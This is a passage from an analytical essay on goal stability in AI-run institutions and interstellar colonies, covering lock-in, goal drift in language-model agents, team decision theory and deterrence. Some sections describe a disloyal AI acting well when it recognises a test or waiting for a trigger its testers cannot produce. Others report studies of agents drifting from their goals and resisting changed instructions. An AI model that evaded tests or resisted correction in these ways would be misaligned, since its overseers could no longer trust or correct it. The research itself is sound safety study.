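Those facts could still sway it, because there are many ways to summarise a complicated situation. For important decisions, the institution would start many copies, give each a different summary with the arguments in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. If the verdict depends on the order of the arguments, something has gone wrong. A judge that knows less can also check one that knows more. If the goal is to preserve democracy and an experienced judge decides to cancel elections for a century, a fresh judge might not follow the reasoning, but it could recognise that the decision breaks a rule the founders never wanted broken.

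If the judges cannot agree, the institution can choose an option that is not ideal but clearly not catastrophic, and keep the troublesome argument away from its AIs in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technology that might raise such questions. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go that far.

Copies of the AI that do routine tasks could return to a tested state often. Other tasks need long experience, so less experienced copies would supervise the ones doing them. An engineer might think about a reactor for years while supervisors who had spent far less time on it approved or rejected each idea. The supervisors might not know which design was best, but they could stop a disastrous one.

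A majority vote among the judges would remove most random drift but not the mistakes they share, as with the vote among copies of a probe's blueprint. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested four times whether AI agents that use software tools stay within their authority. For the three models that overstepped most often, tasks that went wrong at least once went wrong in about 83–86% of runs on average. If nine judges each had an independent 85% chance of making the same mistake, the majority would make it more than 99% of the time.

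To test an AI's loyalty, the institution would simulate situations such as a crisis in which the AI plays a pivotal role, and watch what it does. A disloyal AI would behave well if it recognised the test. Finnveden and colleagues answer that testers at least as capable as the AI would notice any flaw that gave the test away. But the AI could wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a particular very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. To guard against this, the institution would have to supervise the AI closely whenever it received an unprecedented input, or read its internal computations for signs of such a plan. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to invest heavily could make its AIs transparent enough to read in this way.

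They also acknowledge that repeatedly resetting and testing minds could do great harm if those minds have interests of their own. An unscrupulous institution might do it anyway.

### One interpreter or many

Finnveden and colleagues consider two ways to give supervisors a standard to judge by. In a centralised institution, one group of judges interprets the goal, and every other AI tries to do what those judges want. In a decentralised institution, each supervisor understands the goal for itself and checks that the AIs below it still pursue it.

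They tentatively prefer a central interpreter for complex goals. The institution can put a lot of resources into getting each interpretation right. A supervisor can compare an AI's predictions of the interpreter's rulings with the actual rulings, which is easier than checking whether the AI fully shares a complicated set of values. An AI that meets a strange case will ask for a ruling instead of guessing. When a case has no clear answer, a single ruling also lets everyone coordinate, whereas separate supervisors might develop slightly different values and come into conflict. The main disadvantage is that an error by the central interpreter affects everyone, so they suggest having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone applies the result.

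However, they favour a central interpreter only as far as communication allows, and they note that the speed of light, for example, limits communication over interstellar distances. Distance therefore pushes an institution towards the decentralised arrangement, which they think is more likely to lead to conflict.

### A question from 50 light-years away

Suppose an institution's goal is to protect all living things. A colony 50 light-years from the centre wants to mine a moon, but finds chemical patterns that copy themselves, without cells or genes, in the ocean under the moon's ice. The colony's instructions do not specify whether such patterns count as alive. It sends the question to the centre, which receives it 50 years later. If the judges there decide at once, their ruling reaches the colony 100 years after it asked.

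Waiting for the ruling is easy if the colony can mine elsewhere, but harder if the patterns start spreading through its water supply. Destroying them could break the founders' most important rule, and leaving them alone could kill the colony. Either choice settles the matter long before the ruling arrives.

If a hard case came up every ten years, the colony would have about ten cases awaiting rulings at any time, and some of those rulings would depend on others. The centre could shorten this queue by broadcasting all its rulings, so that the colony always had every ruling made more than 50 years ago. That would help with cases that other colonies had already raised, but not with new ones.

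The colony could also start its own copy of the stored judge and get a ruling almost immediately. Since the copy is identical to those at the centre, this need not weaken the goal. But the judge would get its facts from the colony, which wants the moon. Another colony, 50 light-years from the centre on the opposite side, might describe similar patterns differently and get the opposite ruling. Even if both reported to the centre immediately, the earliest correction would arrive a century later, and one colony would have spent that century acting on a ruling the centre rejected.

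One compromise is to follow the local ruling, report the case and accept any correction. This suits decisions that the colony can reverse. Mining is only partly reversible, because the colony could stop in year 100 but could not restore what it had already destroyed.

### Colonies too distant to ask

An institution that only wanted to outlive the Earth could settle a few star systems close enough to stay in contact. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution spread across one or more galaxies would lose communication between its distant parts, but they think this is "perfectly consistent with lock-in". If every expedition leaves with stable values, each colony can keep the original institution's goals without hearing from the others. Two colonies that meet may have developed different methods for pursuing the same goal, and they would resolve their differences by a procedure fixed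 in advance and preserved perfectly in both.

Such a procedure can settle which of two methods to adopt or which of two rulings to keep, but it cannot help if a colony's values have changed so much that it refuses to follow the procedure. It therefore depends on values staying stable, and each colony would have to maintain them locally, without the central interpreter that Finnveden and colleagues would prefer. They do not estimate how much this adds to the risk. Each colony would also need its own judges, supervisors and testers.

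Their definition of lock-in also covers the opposite outcome, in which many independent groups send colonists in different directions and coordination becomes permanently impossible.

They are more confident about some parts of their case than others:

- They regard the preservation of information as solid, along with the ability of an institution that already dominates the world to stay in power, which would include preventing unauthorised departures. The main exception is an encounter with aliens.
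- They are less certain that AIs would stay loyal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They still think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift.
- They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could simply stagnate.
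- Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They consider the arguments strong enough to support a subjective probability of at least 20% that this is feasible.

The 20% is the probability that such a society is possible, not that one will exist. To have an even chance of lasting a trillion years at a constant level of risk, an institution would need a yearly chance of failure of no more than about 7 in 10 trillion. If it needed a million colonies to all remain loyal, each colony's risk would have to be a million times smaller. Adding colonies makes it less likely that every copy of the goal is lost, but more likely that at least one colony abandons it.

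### When the meaning of a goal changes

Most goals refer to concepts, such as "life" or "person", that can change as an AI learns. *AGI and Lock-in* describes this as a source of drift that seems especially hard to handle. It cites Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper on ontological crises, in which an AI replaces its model of the world and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. The colony with the self-copying patterns has a mild version of this problem. An AI that was supposed to protect every person would have a more serious one if it learned to split and merge minds. Its stored instructions would be intact, but it would no longer be clear how many people it had to protect.

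A fresh judge knows what the founders meant by "person" in the cases they discussed. To decide whether a merged mind is a person, it has to learn new concepts, and how it applies the old goal to those concepts is partly a choice. Finnveden and colleagues accept that the line between drift and an appropriate response to new information depends on the goal. Two colonies out of contact could each make a reasonable choice and end up with different goals.

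A 2023 essay in Palladium magazine argues that this problem makes a stable singleton impossible. According to the essay, a successful value changes the world until the assumptions behind it no longer hold. Liberty was a clear idea in 18th-century America, for example, but its success has made it ambiguous. A powerful AI would make the problem worse by speeding up change. An institution could keep its old values only by ignoring reality, and the essay predicts that this would fail.

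The essay also predicts internal factions. A singleton unsure whether to rely on industrial machinery or self-replicating nanotechnology might have to build both to compare them, and the two would compete for space and resources. Specialised parts such as armies, industries and powerful cities would have conflicting practical incentives even if they agreed about ultimate values. With no outside enemy to unite them, they would seek independence from one another.

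Most of the evidence for this comes from human minds and governments. Like the fall of Rome, it is weak evidence about an AI institution, which could restore its officials to an earlier state. The argument about factions is stronger for a singleton spread among the stars, where each colony has its own resources and can act for decades before the centre can respond. But colonies that far apart have less to compete over.

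An institution could avoid new concepts by halting progress, but space travel requires technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution that stopped too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Colonists would also encounter things nobody at home had seen.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that all institutions that think hard enough about philosophy may converge on much the same behaviour. This would undermine their claim that almost any values can be locked in, though the claim could still hold for institutions that refused to think about certain questions. Convergence would help a centre whose colonies kept thinking, because they would reach the same conclusions without consulting it.

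### Proof and the Löbian obstacle

An AI could try to prove mathematically that its successors will pursue its goal. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this idea, in which an agent builds successors that keep its goals and build successors of their own. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with it, now known as the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose that a parent AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The parent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee:

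For every statement φ, if T proves φ, then φ is true.

The parent has to prove this guarantee from its own axioms, and it can't:

1. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T also proves φ.
2. The guarantee covers every statement, so φ could be "0 = 1".
3. If T proved the guarantee, it would therefore prove that 0 = 1. Its proofs would then be worthless.

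The parent can prove the guarantee for a successor that uses weaker axioms, but that successor could prove it only for one with weaker axioms still. The parent could start with the strongest in a series of axiom systems, each able to prove the guarantee for the next. Kowald's probes would need 20,000 generations to cross the galaxy, so the series would need at least 20,000 systems, and more if the probes also redesigned themselves along the way.

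The obstacle limits what an AI can prove about its successors, but they can still be loyal without a proof. A machine that is willing to rely on its own future reasoning has the same reason to rely on an exact copy of itself. The scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* uses tests, comparison and supervision to make loyalty highly likely, which doesn't require a proof.

The Palladium essay treats the obstacle as more serious, suggesting that Löb's theorem, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and other results about self-reference make stable rational agency impossible. It also notes that Yudkowsky's institute spent some 20 years looking for a design with provably stable goals and gave up. That failure is good evidence that such proofs are very hard to find. But the theorems show only that a system cannot fully verify itself, and a system can keep the same goal for a long time without being able to prove that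 it will.

Programs that rewrite their own code already use tests instead of proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues examined coding agents that favour changes that raise their scores on programming benchmarks, and found a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. They measured ability, not loyalty, but a test of loyalty could have the same weakness if a successor passed it and then built successors that would fail it.

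### Measured drift in language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have measured goal drift in language model agents by observing what the agents do, so their results reflect mistakes and confusion as well as changes in goals.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund with instructions to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. Invented news stories and emails pushed the models towards the other aim without ordering them to change. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that a model invests according to its goal, compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. With simple instructions, scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Telling the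 models to pursue their goal and completely ignore the other aim reduced drift significantly.

In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for a while to help cut emissions, then return to cutting emissions directly. Shulman's patient colonists would have to do something similar on a much larger scale. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment decisions showed no drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The models generally drifted more by failing to sell stocks that conflicted with their goal than by buying them.

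When the team replaced the earlier steps with an equally long message repeating one token, drift was mostly much lower, so the length of the record did not seem to be the main cause. The team suspects that models copy patterns from their own earlier behaviour, but considers the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the fund simulation with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps under pressure. They then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run, after it had drifted. Some of them adopted the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the fund experiments. In a simulated emergency room, where the models had to rank patients, most recovered from the older model's mistakes.

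An institution that resets its AIs but keeps their records could have the same problem. A newly reset AI judge in a distant colony would have its original values, but it would learn about the case from records that might have been written by AIs whose values had drifted.

Menon and colleagues also changed some models' goals partway through a run by rewriting their standing instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. A correction sent to a distant colony would have to overcome a much longer record of acting on the old goal.

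An AI's goals can also drift more easily in one direction than another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and a rule to follow throughout, with ten runs of each experiment. Comments in the code urged the models to break the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly followed rules that protected security or privacy, but often broke rules that sacrificed either. When the rule put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth task. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, giving up privacy when the comments said personal data was more useful. Copies of one model would probably drift the same way, so a majority vote among them would not correct this kind of drift.

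Some people would approve of an agent that refuses to weaken security. Supervisors of a distant colony would need a criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift, but according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have not agreed on one.

Agents that learn from experience give the most direct evidence about the danger that worries Finnveden and colleagues. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports tests in which models with a memory of past successes and failures sometimes behaved unsafely, while the same models without a memory never did. In one scenario, particular experiences could trigger an abrupt change. *SEABench* (2026) explains how this could happen without an attacker: an agent that updates itself to succeed at a task or satisfy a user may adopt an overly broad rule and keep following it. These results support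 frequent resets, but a colony that erased everything it learned could not cope with an unfamiliar world.

Sudden failures also appear in very long runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes Vending-Bench, a test in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a destructive loop from which it rarely recovers. These failures have no clear connection to the model running out of room for its records. Occasional inspections of a colony could miss a failure that developed quickly between them.

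These experiments are a limited guide to the AIs that might run colonies. The models in the fund and programming tests date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. The researchers mostly gave the models their goals in written instructions, whereas a colony's builders could also train goals into an AI. Arike and colleagues did not test whether trained goals drift similarly. The tests were also short compared with the 100 years a signal would take to reach the colony 50 light-years away and return. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses two possible remedies for drift, dividing a long-term goal into smaller ones and training agents to check periodically that they are still on course. It found no benchmark in the literature it cites that measures whether either remedy preserves a goal over hours or days.

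The newer models' resistance to pressure suggests that developers can reduce drift, but Menon and colleagues warn that an AI that resists drift may also resist correction. The colony in the example would need a goal that stayed stable through a century of local experience but could still be corrected when the ruling arrived.

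## Coordinating distant copies without messages

Even if every colony kept exactly the goal its makers gave it, the colonies would sometimes fail at things a single mind could do, because each has to act without knowing what the others have learned.

### Two colonies and one decision

Two colonies lie ten light-years apart, and a swarm of mutant probes threatens both within five years. Only one of two countermeasures, A or B, works against this strain, and at first both seem equally likely to work. Both colonies must use the right one, because probes that survived at one star would soon spread back to the other. Each colony tests a captured probe, and each test independently gives the right answer 80% of the time.

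Without sharing results, the colonies do best if each follows its own test. They succeed when both tests are right, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The tests agree 68% of the time (both right in 64% of cases, both wrong in 4%). If the colonies could share results, they could choose one of the two answers by a fixed rule in the other 32% of cases and be right half the time, which would raise their success rate to 64% + 16% = 80%.

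Distance therefore lowers the colonies' chance of success by 16 percentage points, even though they have the same goal. The second test does not improve accuracy, since one test alone is also right 80% of the time. Sharing results helps because the colonies then make the same mistake instead of separate ones. If each colony could defeat its own probes regardless of what happened at the other, distance would not lower their chance of success.

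The loss grows with the number of colonies that must all be right:

| Colonies | Each follows its own test | All use A, whatever the tests show | All share their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 50% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% | 98% |

With four or more colonies that cannot confer, the best plan is to ignore the tests and use whichever countermeasure they chose in advance.

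### Team decision theory

Economists have studied such problems since the 1950s. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different things and may have different information. He and Jacob Marschak developed team theory in a 1972 book. The theory falls between the theory of a single person's decisions and game theory, in which the players may want different things.

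Marschak and Radner noted that a team whose members cannot communicate is mathematically the same as one person with a bad memory. A traveller who visits the first colony, reads its test, chooses a countermeasure, and forgets everything before doing the same at the second would also succeed 64% of the time.

Colonies usually cannot improve on the best fixed plan by watching the same random event, such as the flickering of a distant star, and basing their actions on it. A plan that depends on a random event is a mixture of fixed plans, so it cannot do better than the best of them. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (Brandenburger and La Mura, 2011) proves this, assuming that the event carries no information about the problem itself and that no member has to act twice without remembering the first time.

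Distant copies that share entangled particles can measure them and get results correlated in ways that no advance plan could produce, although they cannot use the particles to send a message. In a standard test, two players each receive a random 0 or 1 and must answer 0 or 1 without communicating. Their answers must match unless both received a 1, in which case they must differ. No advance plan wins more than 75% of the time without entanglement, but players who share entangled particles can win about 85%, according to *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games* (Li, Kikura and colleagues, 2026).

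In *Quantum Telepathy*, Ding and Xu (2026) suggest using the effect for high-speed trading and for sharing work among computers. Li and four colleagues, who all work at a company in this field, propose equipment for a 50-kilometre fibre network that would support 8,000 coordinated decisions a second on each channel.

Entanglement would not help the two colonies fight the probes. To match the other's choice more often, a colony would sometimes have to go against its own test, and it would lose more by being wrong than it would gain by matching. For problems where entanglement does help, each colony would need to carry a supply of particles entangled with the other's and keep them entangled for the whole voyage.

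### How hard it is to find the best plan

The two colonies' planning problem is easy because each has only four possible rules (always A, always B, follow the test, or do the opposite), which makes 16 pairs to compare. If each colony instead received one yes-or-no signal a year for five years and made a choice after each, its plan would have to specify a choice for each of 62 possible signal histories. Each colony would then have 2<sup>62</sup> possible plans, which makes about 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> pairs.

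A planner can often reject most plans without checking them. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, examines whether such a shortcut always exists. In their model, each agent sees part of a changing situation and acts on what it has seen so far, and the result depends on everyone's actions. If one controller sees everything, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If two or more agents see different things, no method can find the best plan in polynomial time for every problem. In the worst case, the time needed probably grows faster than exponentially.

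The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which a player must cover a square board with tiles while obeying rules about which tiles may touch. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one random square and must name a tile for it. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or if their squares are neighbours and their tiles may not touch. They can be sure of losing no points only if both carry the same correct tiling of the entire board. A ten-digit number can give the side length of a board with about 10<sup>20</sup> squares, so a task with a short description can require an enormous plan.

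Even a single joint decision can be hard to plan. In *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis considered two agents who each make one observation and must choose compatible actions. A computer can quickly determine whether any plan guarantees this when both agents have two options, but the problem is NP-complete when one has three. Nobody knows a fast method that always works for NP-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

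These results concern worst cases and perfect plans. Some problems have enough structure to be easy. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts Radner's result that the best rules are simple linear formulas when the uncertainties follow bell curves and the penalty for an error grows with its square. Colonies could also settle for a good plan instead of the best one. But even an AI far more capable than its makers could not work out the best response to every combination of events before its colonies left.

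### Plans made before departure

The simplest remedy is for the colonies to agree on as much as possible before they separate. A shared plan could assign each colony different stars to settle, set dates for joint action, and name a default for cases where all the colonies must make the same choice.

A good default can require a colony to act against its own evidence. Suppose the founders' records show that countermeasure A works against 70% of mutant strains. If both colonies always use A, they succeed 70% of the time, compared with 64% if they follow their tests. Suppose one colony's test then points to B. Given the test and the records, B has a 63% chance of being right, but the colony must still use A under the plan. If it switches to B while the other colony uses A, they are certain to fail.

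Plans can also be shorter if the colonies keep sending each other news. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes a model in which every agent learns everything the others saw and did, but a fixed number of steps late. Two colonies ten light-years apart could do this by continuously broadcasting their records. In year 200, both would know everything that happened at either colony up to year 190. Each could work out the same new plan from those records, and the plan would have to cover only what each colony had learned in the last ten years. If each colony makes one yes-or-no observation a year, the plan must cover about 1,000 possible histories per colony, compared with about 10<sup>30</sup> for a century without contact.

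A shorter delay can never make the best possible result worse, according to a theorem in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011). A team that gets its news sooner could ignore it until later and act as before. Longer delays also make planning much harder. Bernstein and colleagues describe an earlier method for agents who share information every K steps, in which the size of the calculation grows doubly exponentially with K. If the size were 2^(2^K), for example, it would grow from 4 at K = 1 to 65,536 at K = 4.

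Sometimes only one colony needs to wait. If the second colony had 15 years before the probes arrived, the first could act on its own test result at once and announce its choice. The second would hear the announcement ten years later and copy the choice, and they would succeed 80% of the time.

### Promises that other colonies keep

Colonies may also have to deal with strangers on each other's behalf. One online proposal calls all the colonies that descend from one origin a "civilisation tree" and suggests that they act as one party towards everyone else. If an alien ship helped one colony, another could return the favour, and if outsiders attacked one, the rest could respond.

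The colonies would need to recognise each other's promises without contacting the colony that made them, which digital signatures make possible. A colony signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge it. Each colony's identifier could be its parent's identifier followed by its own birth number, so 1.3.2 would be the second colony founded by the third colony of the home star. A stranger could then carry a signed receipt from one colony to another decades away, and the second colony could check who had issued it.

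Each colony could also send out a regular signed message to show that it still existed, and a long silence would prompt its neighbours to investigate. Punishing a stranger who had destroyed a colony would be harder than repaying one who had done a favour, because only the helper would come forward with proof.

A valid signature does not prove that a debt is still unpaid. Suppose a stranger shows copies of one receipt to two colonies 60 light-years apart. Each checks the signature and pays, and neither can learn for 60 years that the other has paid. Naming a single paying colony on each receipt would prevent this, but would make the receipt less useful to a traveller who ended up elsewhere.

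Stolen keys cause a similar problem. If a thief carried a forged receipt to a colony 30 light-years away at half the speed of light, the voyage would take 60 years. A radio warning would take 30, so the owner would have 30 years to discover the theft. If the thief sent it by radio instead, the warning would arrive too late unless the owner discovered the theft immediately.

The proposal has a more basic drawback. The colonies can rely on each other's promises over any distance only if the parts that make and keep promises never change. Otherwise they must stay close enough to renew their agreements from time to time. If they all follow the same rules, they also share the same weaknesses, and a mistake that ruins one colony could ruin the others. Two colonies could avoid that risk by allowing themselves to differ, but each would then be less certain which promises the other would keep.

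### Copies that reason alike

Identical copies might not need an explicit agreement. In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that perfectly rational players in the same position will reach the same conclusion, and that each should take this into account when choosing. He called this "superrationality". He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. If they are bound to choose alike, they can only both cooperate or both betray, so they should cooperate. Hofstadter tried the game on 20 friends, and 14 betrayed the others.

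The friends could only guess at each other's reasoning, but copies of one program have much better grounds for expecting to agree. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a similar idea in functional decision theory (2017). An agent that follows it treats its choice as the output of a calculation, and picks the output that would give the best results if every instance of that calculation produced it. If two copies face the same problem, each chooses as though it were choosing for both.

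Colonies with a shared goal have no reason to betray each other, but this reasoning could still help them find a common plan. If they had left home without a rule for choosing countermeasures, each could ask which rule would work best if both followed it. Using the founders' records, each would calculate that always using A succeeds 70% of the time and following the tests succeeds 64% of the time, so both would choose A without communicating.

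Always using A does better overall than following the tests because it does much better when a colony's test points to A, which happens more often. When a colony's test points to B, however, the chance of success is 51% if both colonies follow their tests and 37% if both use A, so that colony would be tempted to follow its test. To resist, it has to judge the rule as it would have before seeing its result, which is the central idea of a related proposal called updateless decision theory.

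The method breaks down when the copies' histories differ. Suppose that after centuries apart, one colony has seen more strains that A defeats and estimates A's success rate at 70%, while the other has seen fewer and estimates it at 60%. The rules are equally good when the rate is 64%, so the first colony decides always to use A and the second decides to follow its test. They then succeed only when A is right and the second colony's test says so. If the true rate is 65%, that happens 52% of the time, less often than if both had followed the same rule, whichever one it was. The colonies run the same program and have the same goal, but a modest difference in their records has led them to choose incompatible rules.

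The colonies can avoid this by choosing the rule using only records that each knows the other also has, such as the archive they took from home or broadcasts old enough to have reached both. Each would use its private evidence only where the rule called for it. This wastes some information, because a colony may have good reason to think the archive is out of date. It also requires each colony to know exactly what the other has received.

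A perfect simulation of the other colony's mind would not solve the problem either. A colony could use it to predict what the other would do after each possible test result, but it would still not know which result the other had received.

Reasoning alike is a disadvantage when the copies need to act differently. If two identical probes with the same map each choose the best unoccupied star, they will choose the same one. Brandenburger and La Mura analyse a task in which two workers must do two steps in order, without knowing who acts first. The payoff is 4 if they do the steps in order, 1 if both do the first step, and 0 if the first to act does the second step. If both follow the same fixed rule, they can get at most 1, by both doing the first step. Tossing separate fair coins raises the average to 1.25, and weighting the coins two to one towards the first step raises it to 1.33. A pair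 of coins that always landed on opposite sides would raise it to 2.

The makers of two probes can solve this more simply by numbering the probes before launch and instructing the first to take the best star and the second to take the next best.

### Does such a collection count as one agent?

In team theory, colonies that share goals but can't communicate count as a single forgetful agent only if they also share beliefs, because Radner's definition of a team requires both. Two colonies that disagree about how often A works are no longer a team, even if error-correcting codes have kept their goals identical. Procedures for settling differences when colonies meet would help only after the decision had been made.

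Bostrom's test is instead whether a group can solve global coordination problems, which he writes is the essential property all singletons share. Colonies whose values had converged could solve some of these problems without messages. For example, they could avoid Hanson's race by dividing the stars among themselves before leaving, or by each calculating the same division from the same star catalogue. They could not reliably solve problems that depended on fresh information from several places, as the two colonies' problem did. By this test, they would be a singleton for some purposes and not for others.

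Bostrom also describes a singleton that forms through a moral code. Agents who follow the code treat other followers better than non-followers. Once enough agents have accepted the code, the rest may find it in their own interest to join. He adds that it must be feasible to monitor and enforce compliance, and that the code must be specific enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole society.

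Distance weakens the first condition. Suppose that colonies D light-years apart send each other useful designs, and that any colony which breaks the code stops receiving them. News of a breach takes D years to reach a neighbour, and designs already on their way keep arriving for another D years, so the offender loses nothing for 2D years. Suppose also that the yearly gain from breaking the code is half the yearly value of the designs, and that the colony discounts the future at 1% a year. Breaking the code then benefits the colony overall if e<sup>−0.02D</sup> is less than one half, which means D is more than about 35 light-years. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the threshold is about 350 light-years.

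An AI that cared equally about all future years would have no such limit, so a moral code could hold over much greater distances among patient AIs than among impatient ones. But the code works only on colonies that want what the others send. After a few thousand years of its own research, a colony might have little use for its neighbours' designs, and it would then lose almost nothing by breaking the code.

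## Holding colonies by force or forbidding them

A centre that cannot rely on a moral code to keep its colonies loyal might threaten to attack any colony that changes its goals, or it might stop anyone from founding colonies.

Whether force works depends on the balance between attack and defence. Star systems are defence-dominant if holding one takes far fewer resources than capturing it, and in that case the centre could not retake a colony that had drifted. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the centre could punish a disloyal colony, but the colony could strike the centre just as easily.

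### Destroying a colony and recovering one

Suppose the centre learns that a colony ten light-years away has changed its goals, and launches a missile at 90% of the speed of light. The missile needs 11.1 years to arrive and the light from its launch needs ten, so the colony has about 1.1 years of warning, if it sees the launch at all. In general, the warning in years is

W = D × (1/β − 1)

where D is the distance in light-years and β is the speed of the attack as a fraction of the speed of light. For a colony ten light-years away:

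| Speed of attack (fraction of light speed) | Flight time | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 years | 490 years |
| 0.1 | 100 years | 90 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 11.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 0.99 | 10.1 years | 37 days |
| 1 (a laser beam) | 10 years | none |

The centre has equally little time to reconsider. An order to cancel the attack travels at the speed of light, so it reaches the missile before impact only if the centre sends it within 1.1 years of the launch. Suppose the colony's own judges correct the drift five years after it begins. The centre learns of the drift in year 10 and launches at once, then learns of the correction in year 15, almost four years too late to stop the missile.

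The colony has some defences. A one-tonne missile at that speed carries as much energy as 28 billion tonnes of TNT, but even a one-gram pebble in its path would hit it with the energy of 28,000 tonnes of TNT. Clouds of gravel around the system might therefore destroy missiles using few resources. The attacker's last picture of the colony before launch would also be 21 years old when the missile arrived. The attacker could still predict where a planet would be, but not a space station that had changed its orbit at random.

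In *An Alien War Nightmare*, a 2022 post reprinted in *Our Future*, Hanson concludes that advanced civilisations would keep their important resources moving on unpredictable paths, close to where they might need them. The side with more resources nearby would then win each battle. He suspects that moving large amounts of material faster than about 2% of the speed of light would take far too much energy, unless the receiving end could recover it.

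Recovering a colony means moving a lot of material, because the centre must overpower a whole star system's industry and then install a loyal AI. Accelerating a tonne to 90% of the speed of light takes about 6,500 times as much energy as accelerating it to 2%. At 2%, a fleet would need 500 years to cover ten light-years. News of the breakaway would already have taken ten years to reach the centre, so the colony would have had 510 years to prepare. If its industry doubled every century, it would be about 34 times as strong as when it broke away.

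A centre could therefore destroy a nearby colony much sooner than it could recover one. The threat of destruction might keep some colonies obedient, but if the centre carried out the threat, it would lose everything it had hoped to gain from the colony and give every other colony a reason to strike first.

### Stars that nobody can take

The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) considers what would happen if defenders had a lasting military advantage. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way past them. But a society that had already invented everything it ever would could face no new weapons, so if defenders had the advantage at that point, conquest would stop changing who controlled what. MacAskill thinks widespread settlement of space could plausibly lead to this outcome.

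The first division of the stars could then last indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away star systems, but the outcome would still depend heavily on who started with what. Giving stars to whoever arrived first would entrench the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement, and government auctions would entrench the richest. Even a carefully designed procedure could lock in its designers' mistakes. MacAskill adds that the division could come surprisingly soon after AI began to accelerate technology, because a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

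Defence-dominance would help a centre as long as its colonies stayed loyal, because no rival or mutant probe could dislodge them. But it would also protect a colony whose goals had drifted. The centre could no longer compel obedience once the colony had built its defences, perhaps a few decades after landing, so it would have to get the colony's goals right before departure. It would also have to send its probes early, because the first to arrive would keep the territory, which rewards the speed that drives Hanson's colonisation race.

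### One colony that can destroy the rest

Jordan Stone's 2025 essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that settlement makes a civilisation less safe. Spreading out does protect it from asteroids, nuclear wars and exploding stars, which can destroy only so much. But Stone worries about disasters that spread by themselves:

- Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. It would expand at the speed of light and destroy all the matter it met.
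- Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter on contact.
- Self-replicating probes could carry weapons and attack every inhabited star.

Stone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being physically possible and would certainly end a galactic civilisation. Stone gives strange matter a 20% chance of being possible and an 80% chance of being able to end such a civilisation. Stone considers self-replicating machines certainly possible and gives them a 75% chance of being able to end one.

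The argument is that if any colony can start such a disaster, the risk grows with the number of colonies. Suppose each star system has one chance in 100 billion per year of starting one. A civilisation occupying one system would reach a 50% chance of disaster after about 69 billion years. With 100 million independent systems, it would reach that chance after about 690 years, although the disaster might then take up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

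The calculation assumes that the risk per system never falls. If it halved every 1,000 years, the 100 million systems would have about a 24% chance of never starting a disaster. The calculation also assumes that the colonies act independently. In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone notes that if every star system ran the same program, they would all do roughly the same thing, so the chance of disaster would be close to either zero or one. Preserving a shared goal would then be a way to prevent disasters as well as to keep control.

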